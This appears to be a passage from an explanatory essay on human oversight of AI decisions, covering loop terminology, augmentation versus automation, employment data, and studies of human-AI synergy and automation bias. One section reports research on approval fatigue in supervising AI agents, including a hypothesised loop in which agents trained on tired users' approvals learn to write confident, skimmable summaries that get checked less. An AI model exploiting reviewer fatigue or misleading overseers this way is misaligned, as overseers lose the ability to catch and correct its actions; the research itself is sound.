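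The clash arises because the two papers answer different questions. Baum and Laux ask whether the process needs a person's act, and Natarajan and colleagues ask who leads. Crossing the questions gives a small grid:

| | A person's act is required | No act is required |
|---|---|---|
| **A person leads** | A physician prescribes with AI advice. Baum and Laux: human in the loop. Natarajan and colleagues: AI in the loop | Empty for individual decisions |
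| **AI leads** | A bank blocks a payment that AI has flagged only after staff confirm. Both: human in the loop | Inspectors correct an automatic sorter if needed. Baum and Laux: human on the loop. Natarajan and colleagues: human in the loop |

One cell is empty because a person can't make a decision without doing something. If someone sets a rule in advance and a machine applies it, the person leads on the rule and the machine leads on each case. But a person who has to act isn't necessarily making the decision. Bank staff, for example, may have to confirm every flag without adding anything of their own.

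Each of the three occupied cells is called "human in the loop" in at least one vocabulary. A hospital that buys software described this way could therefore get a tool that advises its doctors or one that decides unless they object. The hospital would learn more by asking what happens if the doctor does nothing, and whose judgement produces the answer.

### Finding out who leads

The first of those questions can be answered from the system's design, but the second depends on how people behave. A clinician who accepts every suggestion formally leads, because she can refuse, but she may add no more than a loan officer who always follows the credit score.

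A clinician's high acceptance rate doesn't prove that she has stopped thinking, because she may have reached the same conclusions on her own. The cases in which she would have decided differently from the AI are more informative. Suppose two clinicians each see 1,000 patients, and each would have agreed with the AI on 900 of them without seeing its advice. In the other 100 cases, one follows the AI 95 times and the other 50 times. Their overall acceptance rates, 99.5% and 95%, look similar, although the first clinician switches to the AI's answer almost twice as often. A hospital could collect these figures by having clinicians record a provisional decision before they see the AI's suggestion.

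Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult that runs in the background during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A clinician has to acknowledge a red alert before going on, but can leave the decision unchanged. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) tracked the share of visits that ended with the signal still red. They also ran the tool for clinicians who could not see its output, which showed how often the signal would have stayed red without any advice. OpenAI funded the study and helped with the analysis.

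At first the share was 35–40% in both groups, so the alerts were changing little. Penda then made the tool more reliable and began coaching its staff. The share fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts but stayed at 40% among those who didn't, so easier patients are unlikely to explain the drop.

It is less clear whether the clinicians still led. Penda told each of them how often they left a visit in red and how they ranked against colleagues. By the end, about one in ten clinicians left no visits in red. A manager may see that as excellent uptake, but it could also mean that a clinician no longer dares to disagree with the tool. Clinicians had grounds to disagree, since independent physicians found a meaningful diagnostic error in only 46.2% of the visits where the diagnosis ended in red. Low rates could also have a better explanation, because clinicians seem to have learned to avoid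 some mistakes before the tool pointed them out. The share of visits that started with a red signal fell from 45% to 35% in the group with alerts.

In a later randomised trial of the tool, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, so they clearly weren't accepting it automatically. They may have departed from it too often, since the experts rated 91.8% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28.4% of cases.

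Experts in the trial rated the AI group's treatment plans more highly, but the rate of treatment failure within 14 days did not differ significantly after adjustment (2.2% in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group). Failures were rarer than expected, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

Natarajan and colleagues ask for outcome trials like this one because they show whether adding the AI changes anything for patients. Such trials cannot show by themselves whether the clinician or the AI leads. A null result could occur because clinicians ignored the tool, or because they followed it and its advice made little difference to recovery. An evaluator also needs a record of the cases where clinicians and the tool disagreed.

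### When the machine picks the options

If a model chooses which options a person sees, the person has no chance to reject its assessment of the options it left out. Records of disagreement therefore don't capture this influence.

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, built such a system for a game in which players fight a forest fire on a grid of 100 tiles. At each turn the player picks one burning tile to put out. An AI agent scores all the burning tiles, and the scores are rescaled so that the worst is 0 and the best is 1. The system then offers the player only those tiles for which

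score + *W* ≥ 1 − *ε*

where *W* is a small random boost and the designers set *ε* between 0 and 1. The best tile is always on offer. At *ε* = 1 the player can choose any burning tile. At *ε* = 0 there is usually only the AI's favourite left to click.

In a study with 1,600 participants, players did best when *ε* was about 0.1, scoring about 30% better than players without help and about 2% better than the AI agent alone. At that setting, they chose among tiles that the AI rated almost as highly as its first choice, so the AI had most of the control.

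Baum and Laux would place the player in the loop at every setting, even with a single tile on offer, because the game waits for a click. The label "AI in the loop" fits at *ε* = 1 and is plainly wrong at *ε* = 0, but there is no obvious point in between where it stops being true. The same doubt applies to the treatment plans in the table by Natarajan and colleagues, where a physician selects from AI-generated candidates and tailors the final plan. She still leads if she can prescribe something that isn't on the list, but if the software accepts only listed plans, she shares the lead with whoever or whatever wrote the list. An auditor should therefore check whether the system lets people choose options that aren't on the list, and how often they do.

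### From assistant to agent

An AI assistant can also become the leader over time. Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, apply the distinction to AI agents. Early systems often have AI in the loop, where the agent analyses and recommends while a person keeps full control. Once the agent can carry out actions itself, it begins to gain authority. People then step in only when there is high risk or uncertainty, or when a policy requires it. Cheng and Cheng follow Natarajan and colleagues in calling this later stage "human in the loop", even though some steps wait for approval and others do not.

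They propose moving the rules for human involvement from individual applications into one shared component. It would determine when to involve a person, whom to ask, what that person may do (approve, correct or only monitor) and which channel to use. It would also record the answers. If people repeatedly approve similar actions, the agent may be able to take them safely on its own. If people often override it, it may need tighter limits.

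It is risky to infer from reviewers' approvals that they are no longer needed. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also cite evidence that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Under the rule that Cheng and Cheng suggest, approvals from tired reviewers would justify removing the reviewers. A company that wants to use approvals as evidence should first plant bad actions and check that its reviewers still refuse them.

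## The argument that AI should augment people rather than replace them

AI augments people when it increases what they can do while they keep the task, and replaces them when it does the task so that no person does it any longer. A company that removes its reviewers because they keep approving an AI agent's actions has moved from augmentation to replacement. In a 2022 interview with Stanford HAI, Russ Altman proposed human control as the default, with autonomous systems used "only rarely under special circumstances". He said that a company's profit motive is not a sufficient reason to hand control to AI.

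A default puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to depart from it. An airbag has to inflate faster than anyone can react, so Altman could accept it as a special circumstance. "Rarely" is harder to interpret, because it could refer to the number of decisions or to the kinds. The grape sorter that judges 2,800 berries a second makes about 80 million decisions in an eight-hour shift, so by number, decisions made by machines alone are already common. Altman's claim is more plausible if it refers to kinds of decision, such as diagnoses or loans.

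The interview was short, and Altman mostly stated his view without arguing for it. Five premises, each with defenders of its own, could support it:

1. People should keep authority over decisions that affect people.
2. Someone who has to answer for a decision must be able to make it.
3. A person and an AI together decide better than either does alone.
4. Replacing workers moves income and bargaining power from them to the owners of the machines.
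5. People must keep the skill to step in when the machine fails.

Some of these premises are about control and others about jobs, and a factory could keep one without the other. It could dismiss ninety inspectors and give one supervisor full power over ten automatic lines, which would keep human control. If it instead kept all ninety but had them approve rejections they had no time to judge, they would have little control.

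### Authority over decisions that affect people

When a bank refuses someone a loan, the applicant may know something the form didn't ask about, such as the fact that a former partner ran up one of their debts. A loan officer with authority can listen and change the result, but a program that scores a fixed set of answers can't unless its designers foresaw the case. In the abstract for his talk at Stanford HAI's 2022 conference, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman wrote that human control matters more as applications become consequential or life-critical, as in medicine, transport and the military.

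But human authority over each case can leave the affected person worse off. In Green and Chen's experiment, people had the final say over the predictions, and they introduced racial bias through how they used the risk scores. Automating decisions can also give people more control over their own lives. For example, a person with diabetes whose insulin pump adjusts the dose through the night can sleep instead of waking to check their blood sugar.

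A defender can reply that the patient chose the pump and can switch it off, so a person still has authority over what matters. This is a good reply, but it changes the premise, because people can have authority over the rule and over appeals even when the individual decisions are fully automated. The original premise is still largely convincing where an appeal would come too late, as with an operation that a surgeon can't reverse.

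### Someone who can answer for the decision

Someone harmed by a decision may want an explanation, compensation or a change in the rules. Blaming an individual for the harm is fair only if they could have decided otherwise. This is the reason for the second premise, that whoever is accountable for a decision must be able to make it.

The main challenge to this argument is Madeleine Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that blaming the person nearest to an automated system protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew suddenly had to fly by hand. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' serious mistakes, but Elish wanted more attention on the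 automation that had put them in that position.

An organisation that insists on a human decider may therefore end up with someone to blame for bad decisions but no one who can prevent them. Defenders of the argument can reply that its premise requires a person with the time, information and authority to refuse. If the organisation can't provide those, it should instead hold responsible the people who chose the system and set its limits.

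Under product liability, a manufacturer can be liable for a faulty brake even if no employee inspected it. A similar rule for AI would require somebody to control the system, but not to approve each of its outputs. A buyer with a faulty brake mostly needs compensation and a recall. The rule may not be enough for an asylum seeker, who needs reasons for the refusal of her claim and a person who can reconsider it.

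### Better decisions together

Only the third premise implies more accurate decisions. It requires synergy, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either alone. Suppose that in a hundred cases the person alone makes six errors, the AI alone makes two, and the pair makes three. The pair does better than the person but worse than the AI, so anyone who cares only about the number of errors would automate. A defender of augmentation could still object that the person prevents the few really harmful errors. Experiments are needed to settle this for each task, and where there is no synergy, the other premises have to justify the extra errors.

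### Income and bargaining power

*The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) makes the economic case for augmentation. If AI lets workers do things they couldn't do before, employers still need them, so workers can demand a share of the gains. Workers lose that bargaining power if AI copies what they already do, because employers can then manage without them.

Brynjolfsson's argument depends on who owns knowledge. Much of what a business needs to know used to exist only in its employees' heads, where no employer could own it. Once the business has turned that knowledge into software, it can own, copy and sell it. For example, the only inspector in a plant who can tell a harmless blemish from a crack is in a good position to ask for a raise, but much less so after a model has learned from 50,000 of her labels. Brynjolfsson expects political power to follow economic power. The "trap" of his title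 is a stable situation in which people without either cannot improve their position.

He also thinks that several groups have too much incentive to automate. Researchers like to copy a human ability because they know the task is possible. Managers can replace a worker with a machine without redesigning the rest of the business. The US tax code also favours capital. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37% on wages but 20% on long-term capital gains, and a firm without employees pays no payroll tax. A firm might therefore automate a job even if augmenting the worker would create more value for society.

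To show the limits of automation, Brynjolfsson imagines that engineers in ancient Greece had automated every job of their time. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, pottery and automated healing chants, but no modern medicine. Most economic value since then has come from new goods and services. The argument works against machines that only copy existing work, but it is weaker against machines that can do research, since those could produce the new goods too.

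Automation also makes output cheaper, which benefits everyone who buys it. Brynjolfsson agrees, and accepts that a fully automated economy could in principle share its wealth widely. He doubts that it would, because people whose work nobody needs would have little power to demand a share. He compares this with free trade, where economists proposed that the winners compensate the losers and the winners did not do so. That is a reason to distrust promises of compensation, but it also suggests securing the compensation before the jobs go, as an alternative to augmentation.

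A second benefit of automation, which Brynjolfsson also grants, is relief from dangerous, dull or dirty work. Standing at a belt picking out bad items strains the body, and an inspector may be glad to stop, but whether she is better off depends on what she does next and what it pays.

The objection that augmented workers can displace other workers is harder to answer. If AI lets one inspector do the work of two, a plant with the same orders needs half as many inspectors, even though AI hasn't taken over the whole task from any of them. Brynjolfsson's counterexample is the jet engine, which let each pilot carry passengers much further in an hour. The number of pilots still grew because so many more people wanted to fly. Whether employment grows in this way depends on how strongly demand responds to a lower price, and cheaper inspection won't double demand for bottled beer. Augmentation therefore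 keeps a person involved in the task but doesn't guarantee any given number of jobs.

Brynjolfsson himself writes that most technologies both augment and automate, and that officials could hardly tell in advance which technologies will augment workers and which will replace them. He proposes changing taxes and training incentives instead of banning particular uses.

### What the employment data show

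In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for AI's effects on jobs in payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could take over. They found no economy-wide loss of jobs. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and about 4% in the most exposed group.

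Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. That gap was 15% in July 2025. It came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, since dismissals and departures did not increase. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

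Anthropic's data on how people use its model Claude separate requests that hand over a task from requests in which the user works on it with the model. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly handed tasks over, but showed no such pattern where they mostly worked with the model. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues included both kinds of use in the same analysis, occupations one standard deviation higher in handing tasks over had about 10 percentage points less employment growth for the youngest group. Occupations where people worked with the model more had slightly higher growth for workers over 40.

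Brynjolfsson's 2022 argument would predict this pattern. But the usage data only describe what users type, so they don't show what employers plan. A programmer who has Claude write a whole function may keep her job and write more software.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap they found. Employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 18 points relative to the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of workers with a degree reduces the gap to about 9 points, and adding interest rates and remote work brings it to 8, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The education adjustment might remove part of a real AI effect, if AI is best at the written, teachable knowledge that graduates bring to a first job. But the gap might equally shrink because something else has hurt graduates.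 The gap is also larger in the payroll records than in national surveys.

In *Looking for the Ladder*, a response to the first version of the study, from August 2025, Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet blame interest rates. Job advertisements in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as the US central bank began to raise rates and over six months before ChatGPT appeared. Exposed occupations are concentrated in sectors such as finance and information, which are especially sensitive to borrowing costs.

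They also point out that a general hiring freeze can look like a decline that affects only the young. For example, an occupation might have equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and hire and dismiss nobody for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. Each older group keeps its size because younger colleagues move up into it.

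The timing is a strong objection to blaming AI for the drop in early 2023, when few firms were using it seriously. The objection is weaker for later years, because the gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept that rates affect overall employment but doubt that they explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more. In their data, adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates leaves the 18-point difference almost unchanged. Ageing probably isn't the whole explanation either, since they found that young workers in exposed occupations did not leave the age group any faster than before.

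Two studies of recent graduates seem to disagree, but both could be right. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used a national household survey and found no spike in graduate unemployment in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers, even after counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, reports that new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. An average over all graduates dilutes a problem that affects a few subjects, and a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop doesn't count as unemployed.

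Other evidence suggests that the difficulty lies in getting hired. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that US unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022 because people take longer to find work, not because they lose jobs faster. But Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, attribute about half of the fall in the job-finding rate since mid-2023 to less exposed workers, so AI can't be the only cause. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, found that permanent hires of young people in France fell more in exposed occupations, while total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

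The claim that augmented workers displace others has only partial support. In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) studied companies in 41 countries and inferred from job advertisements which ones had adopted generative AI. Junior staff became a smaller share of the workforce at the adopters' foreign branches, but mainly because the branches employed more senior people rather than fewer juniors. The share alone would therefore exaggerate the harm to juniors. Such a comparison could still miss job losses at competitors that lose business to the adopters.

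These studies make it fairly likely that AI is one reason young people find it harder to start in some occupations. They don't yet show the broad transfer from workers to owners that Brynjolfsson warned about. None of them measures bargaining power directly, and base pay has barely changed so far in the payroll data. Firms that hire few juniors now could also have fewer experienced people to call on later when their systems fail.

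### Keeping the skill to step in

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied how people run industrial plants, described the problem with human backup in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to an operator, who has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But even a motivated person can't concentrate for much more than half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Taking over is also hard, because manual skills fade without use and a person who has only been watching has little sense of what the plant is doing.

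The first operators of an automated plant can draw on years of manual work that their successors never did. A more reliable machine makes this problem worse, because it gives people less practice and leaves them only the unusual failures to handle. This weakens the fifth premise, which calls for a skilled person to stand by, because people lose their skill while standing by.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. Both require people to do the task, which takes production or training time. An alternative is to design the process so that nobody has to take over in an emergency. A conveyor belt, unlike an aircraft in flight, can be stopped to give an engineer time to think.

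Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's irony to AI agents and conclude that agents push people out of the loop in practice, even when every action still needs approval. The user has to pursue her own goal while checking the agent. To check it properly, she has to follow a long plan, remember what the agent has already done, and judge each step as an expert would. Agents also produce material faster than she can read it.

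Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop that could make this worse, though they don't show that it has happened. A tired user approves plans that merely sound good. If developers treat her approvals as a sign of success and train the next version of the agent on them, the agent learns to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which users check even less carefully.

Their position paper draws on uneven evidence. It includes developers' own accounts of losing concentration and research on other activities, such as a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That study is weak evidence about supervising an agent. Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands is more direct, since the testers blocked fewer of them as a session went on, but it measured fatigue within one session and not the loss of skill over months. Breaks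 and shorter shifts help a tired reviewer, while a reviewer who has forgotten how to do the work needs to do some of it without AI, as Mitchell and colleagues also recommend.

They reply to several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while it is still working. Another objection is that better-behaved AI will make oversight unnecessary. They answer that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training AI on users' approval is a poor way to achieve it, because people tend to prefer fluent and agreeable output even when it makes them less careful.

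Someone could accept all of this and still favor replacing the reviewers. If tired reviewers stop only one dangerous command in twenty, a company might do better with an automatic check and strict limits on what the agent can access. Mitchell and colleagues would rather give reviewers the support they need. That is better when a trained and rested reviewer catches errors that the automatic check misses, which a company can find out by testing both on the same planted errors.

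### Whether it has to be one or the other

In *Artificial Intelligence and Management* (2021), the management scholars Sebastian Raisch and Sebastian Krakowski argue against choosing between automation and augmentation. They were responding to business books that advised companies to prefer augmentation. In their view, the two depend on each other, and a company that pursues only one will run into trouble. They call this the automation–augmentation paradox.

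On a sorting line, for example, inspectors first work alongside a model and label its mistakes. When the model is good enough, the plant lets it sort alone. When the plant later introduces a new product, the model makes more errors and the inspectors have to come back to teach it. Automation may also create related work, such as studying the reject records to find out which machine is damaging the goods. Letting the model sort alone saves the plant from paying people for decisions that no longer need them, but the plant still needs to keep some inspectors to teach the model about new products.

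This is a good reason for a company not to apply "augment, don't replace" to everything it does. The company still has to choose between the two for a particular decision at a particular time, such as whether to hold the piston for the inspector.

Shneiderman attacks a related assumption, that more automation must mean less human control. The ten-level scale by Sheridan and Verplank has this built in, since each step up takes something away from the person. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Shneiderman put human control and automation on separate axes, which gives four combinations:

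| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Riding a bicycle, playing the piano | Taking a picture with a phone camera |
| **Low human control** | A mousetrap | An airbag, a pacemaker |

He uses the phone camera to argue for having both automation and human control. Software sets the focus and the exposure, while the user chooses the subject and the moment and can see the result before pressing the button. The example is convincing because the software and the user control different things. But either the software or the user must still set the exposure for a given picture, even if the user can override the software.

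In a factory, high control and high automation could mean that the machine rejects items automatically while engineers can see what it rejects, change its threshold and stop the belt. The individual decisions are then fully automated, but people remain in charge of the system. Many automatic systems already satisfy Altman's default if it requires only this kind of control. If it requires a person to make each decision, the five premises have to justify that requirement, which they do much better for some decisions than for others.

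### When the decision is only whether a bottle is cracked

Suppose a camera in a bottling plant checks empty bottles for cracks and a piston removes the suspect ones. A bottle has no interests, so no one needs to review a rejection for its sake. The people affected are the customers who could cut themselves on cracked bottles that the camera misses. They have good reason to want a person to decide how many cracked bottles are tolerable and how cautious the camera should be, but that person can set the threshold without judging each bottle.

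The bottler is responsible for broken glass in a drink whether a person or a camera inspected the bottle. An inspector who had to approve hundreds of rejections an hour would do little except take the blame for mistakes. Accountability instead requires a manager who knows how many cracked bottles escape detection and has the power to stop the line.

Accuracy is nearly all that matters in bottle inspection, so the premise about joint performance applies in full. The plant has a reason to keep an inspector at the belt if she and the camera together let through fewer cracked bottles than the camera alone, without wasting too much time or glass. Otherwise, it would need a different reason to keep her there.

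One argument for keeping a bottle inspector instead of letting a camera replace her could be that she needs the work. Losing this job is as serious for her as losing an office job is for a clerk, and the plant may owe her retraining, other work or a share of the savings. But her need for the job doesn't affect how well the camera detects cracks. Augmentation may not save her job either, because the plant won't necessarily sell more bottles when each inspector can check twice as many, so it may need fewer inspectors.

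Whether the plant must preserve an inspector's skill depends on what happens when the camera fails. If people are supposed to take over at full speed, they need regular practice at that speed. If the belt stops instead, they don't need that practice, but someone must still be able to recognise a type of crack that is new to the system. An inspector could keep that ability by regularly sorting a tray of bottles that includes some with known cracks, without seeing the camera's results.

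## Whether a person and an AI decide better together than alone

An inspector who checks a camera's decisions can correct its mistakes, but she can also overrule it when it is right. If all errors do equal harm, keeping her at the belt is worthwhile only if she corrects more mistakes than she introduces.

### Good and bad overrides

Suppose an AI decides 1,000 cases and gets 950 of them right. A reviewer corrects 20 of its 50 errors (40%) but also overturns 3% of its 950 correct decisions, an average of 28.5 cases. The final decisions are right in 941.5 cases on average, so accuracy falls from 95% to 94.15%.

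This reviewer is careful enough to leave 97% of the correct decisions alone, but she still lowers accuracy. Correct decisions are 19 times as common as errors, so she has far more chances to spoil a decision than to repair one.

Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of its correct decisions that she wrongly overturns. She adds *c*(1 − *a*) to the accuracy and takes away *wa*, so she breaks even when

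*w* = *c*(1 − *a*) / *a*

For an AI that is 95% accurate and a reviewer who corrects 40% of its errors, this is 0.4 × 0.05 / 0.95, or about 2.1%. The limit becomes much stricter as the AI improves:

| AI's accuracy | Errors in 1,000 cases | Errors corrected (40%) | Break-even rate of wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 80 | 10% |
| 90% | 100 | 40 | 4.4% |
| 95% | 50 | 20 | 2.1% |
| 99% | 10 | 4 | 0.4% |

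If an AI is 99% accurate, a reviewer who catches every error will still make the results worse if she overturns more than about 1% of the correct decisions. She also has little reason to check closely. Gérard Cachon, who studies business operations at the Wharton School, points out in *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, from Wharton Human AI Research, that careful reviewers rarely find errors when the AI is usually right, so employees make less effort and it costs the firm more to motivate them.

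The formula weights all errors equally. If each error that the reviewer catches would have done ten times as much harm as each error she introduces, the break-even rate at 95% accuracy rises from 2.1% to 21%. A reviewer who lowers accuracy can therefore still reduce total harm if she is good at catching the most harmful errors.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatologists answer multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing the answer of CORA, an AI system that looks up medical texts and cites them. The dermatologists' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

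That is a large improvement over the physicians alone. But the study's counts imply that CORA's answer was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians gave the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong. To match CORA's accuracy, they could have given a wrong answer in at most 31 of the 644 decisions where it was right (4.8%), but they did so in 67 (10.4%). Accepting all of CORA's answers would have been about five percentage points more accurate.

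CORA's lead might be smaller with real patients. The questions came from public collections, which may have been in the underlying model's training data. On open-ended questions from newer case reports, CORA with a Llama 4 model was right only 62.2% of the time, although the different format makes this score hard to compare with the earlier one.

### What experiments show on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for synergy across experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They searched three databases and kept 74 of 5,126 papers. These reported 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes, or separate measurements of how much the combination helped or hurt.

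To compare tasks with different scoring, they used Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of individual scores. Compared with the better of the two working alone, people and AI together scored −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), a small loss by the usual conventions. Compared with people alone, the combination scored +0.64, a medium to large gain. On average, AI improved people's work, but an organisation that cared only about the measured results would have done better to use whichever was stronger alone.

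The average hides a large difference. Where people were better than the AI, working together improved on both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person cost 0.54. Two tasks from one of the studies illustrate this. The researchers used the same kind of interface, recruited from the same pool of participants, and set the AI's accuracy at 73% in both:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | At least one right, if errors were independent |
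|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |

The last column is a simple calculation, not a result of the study. It estimates how well someone could do if they always knew whether to believe the person or the AI. By that measure, both tasks had room for synergy, but people achieved it only on the bird task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Malone makes the same point in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. This explanation is plausible, but the analysis didn't test it directly.

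If this is right, it weakens the case for relying on human review of strong AI systems. Organisations are most tempted to automate a decision when the AI is better than their staff, but in those cases a reviewer is least likely to know when to overrule it.

The combined result also differed by kind of task. It was −0.27 for decisions, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, and +0.19 for creating content, such as text or images. The figure for creating content comes from only 34 effect sizes, and its confidence interval includes zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think that creative work divides more naturally, because a person can supply the idea while AI fills in the routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between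 the two answers. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of the task to each in advance. Their average was +0.22, but it is far too uncertain to rely on.

The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so few of them used anything like today's language models. Many took place online with untrained participants, and the results varied greatly between experiments. Comparing the combination with the better of the person or the AI alone is also a demanding test, because a manager can pick the better one only after finding out which it is. Still, a manager who doesn't know which is better has no grounds for assuming that the combination is best.

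Newer systems haven't changed the average. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update by the same research group, puts the loss at −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes that compared people with and without AI came with a test of the AI alone. The others can show that AI helps people, but not whether the two together do better than the AI alone.

Individual studies still find synergy. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did better than the model alone. They also did better with the AI than without it on questions it could not solve alone, so they can't simply have copied its answers. The paper attributes this to skill in questioning the AI, checking for errors and relying on it to the right degree. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a less encouraging randomised trial of doctors, also from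 2026. AI improved their diagnoses compared with conventional resources, but doctors and AI together did not clearly beat AI alone.

### Whether people had a chance to learn

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) object to the 2024 result in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, because people who never find out which answers were right can hardly learn when to trust an AI. They reviewed all 74 studies and found that the typical one was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. Only 10 gave participants outcome feedback, which means showing them the correct answer after each case.

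Berger and colleagues then compared the measured synergy with and without feedback. The figures in brackets are 95% credible intervals, the ranges that probably contain the true value:

| | No outcome feedback | Outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Studies in which the AI explained its answers | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

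Vaccaro and colleagues found that explaining the AI's answers made no significant difference on average. Berger and colleagues think this is because explanations help only people who can check them against results. A fluent explanation can make a wrong answer look as convincing as a right one, but a participant who gets feedback can learn, for instance, that the AI is usually wrong when it bases its answer on the background of a picture.

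The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Only one interval in the table clearly excludes zero, and it shows a loss for explanations without feedback. The positive figure for explanations with feedback comes from 24 effect sizes. None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may differ in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked a dozen such differences and found the same direction each time, but they say that only new experiments could establish a cause.

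Learning may also fail to produce synergy. In three studies with records of every case, participants learned over time to follow an AI that was better than they were, as long as they had useful signals to learn from. That would bring their results closer to the AI's, but to do better than the AI, they would also have to learn to recognise its mistakes.

The argument matters in practice because workplaces differ in how much feedback they can give people on their decisions. A plant can cut open rejected parts and tell the inspector the next day which were cracked. A loan officer who refuses an applicant never finds out whether they would have repaid. It is therefore more reasonable to hope for synergy in the plant than in the bank, and plant managers who want it should probably start by showing inspectors which of their decisions were right.

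### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own careful judgement. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in front of them. The experts' estimates improved overall with the AI. But in about 7% of the AI-aided assessments, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong estimate under the AI's influence (a commission error). Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, but it did make them larger.

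In the experiment with dermatologists, Chanda and colleagues found that citations could make people too trusting. When physicians had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of CORA's citations supported its answer. They kept it in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought at least one citation did. The difference is large, though the numbers are small. The physicians also sometimes trusted CORA too little, failing to adopt its correct answer in 61 of the 171 cases where they had been wrong.

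A reviewer can accept bad advice from an AI and reject good advice in the same session. Telling her to be more sceptical would lead her to accept less bad advice but also to reject more good advice.

### The radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of how experts combine an AI's judgement with their own. In the study, 227 professional radiologists judged chest X-rays from 324 past patients. For each medical condition, the radiologist estimated the probability that the patient had it and recommended whether to follow it up. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, and the experiment varied whether they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI had only the X-ray.

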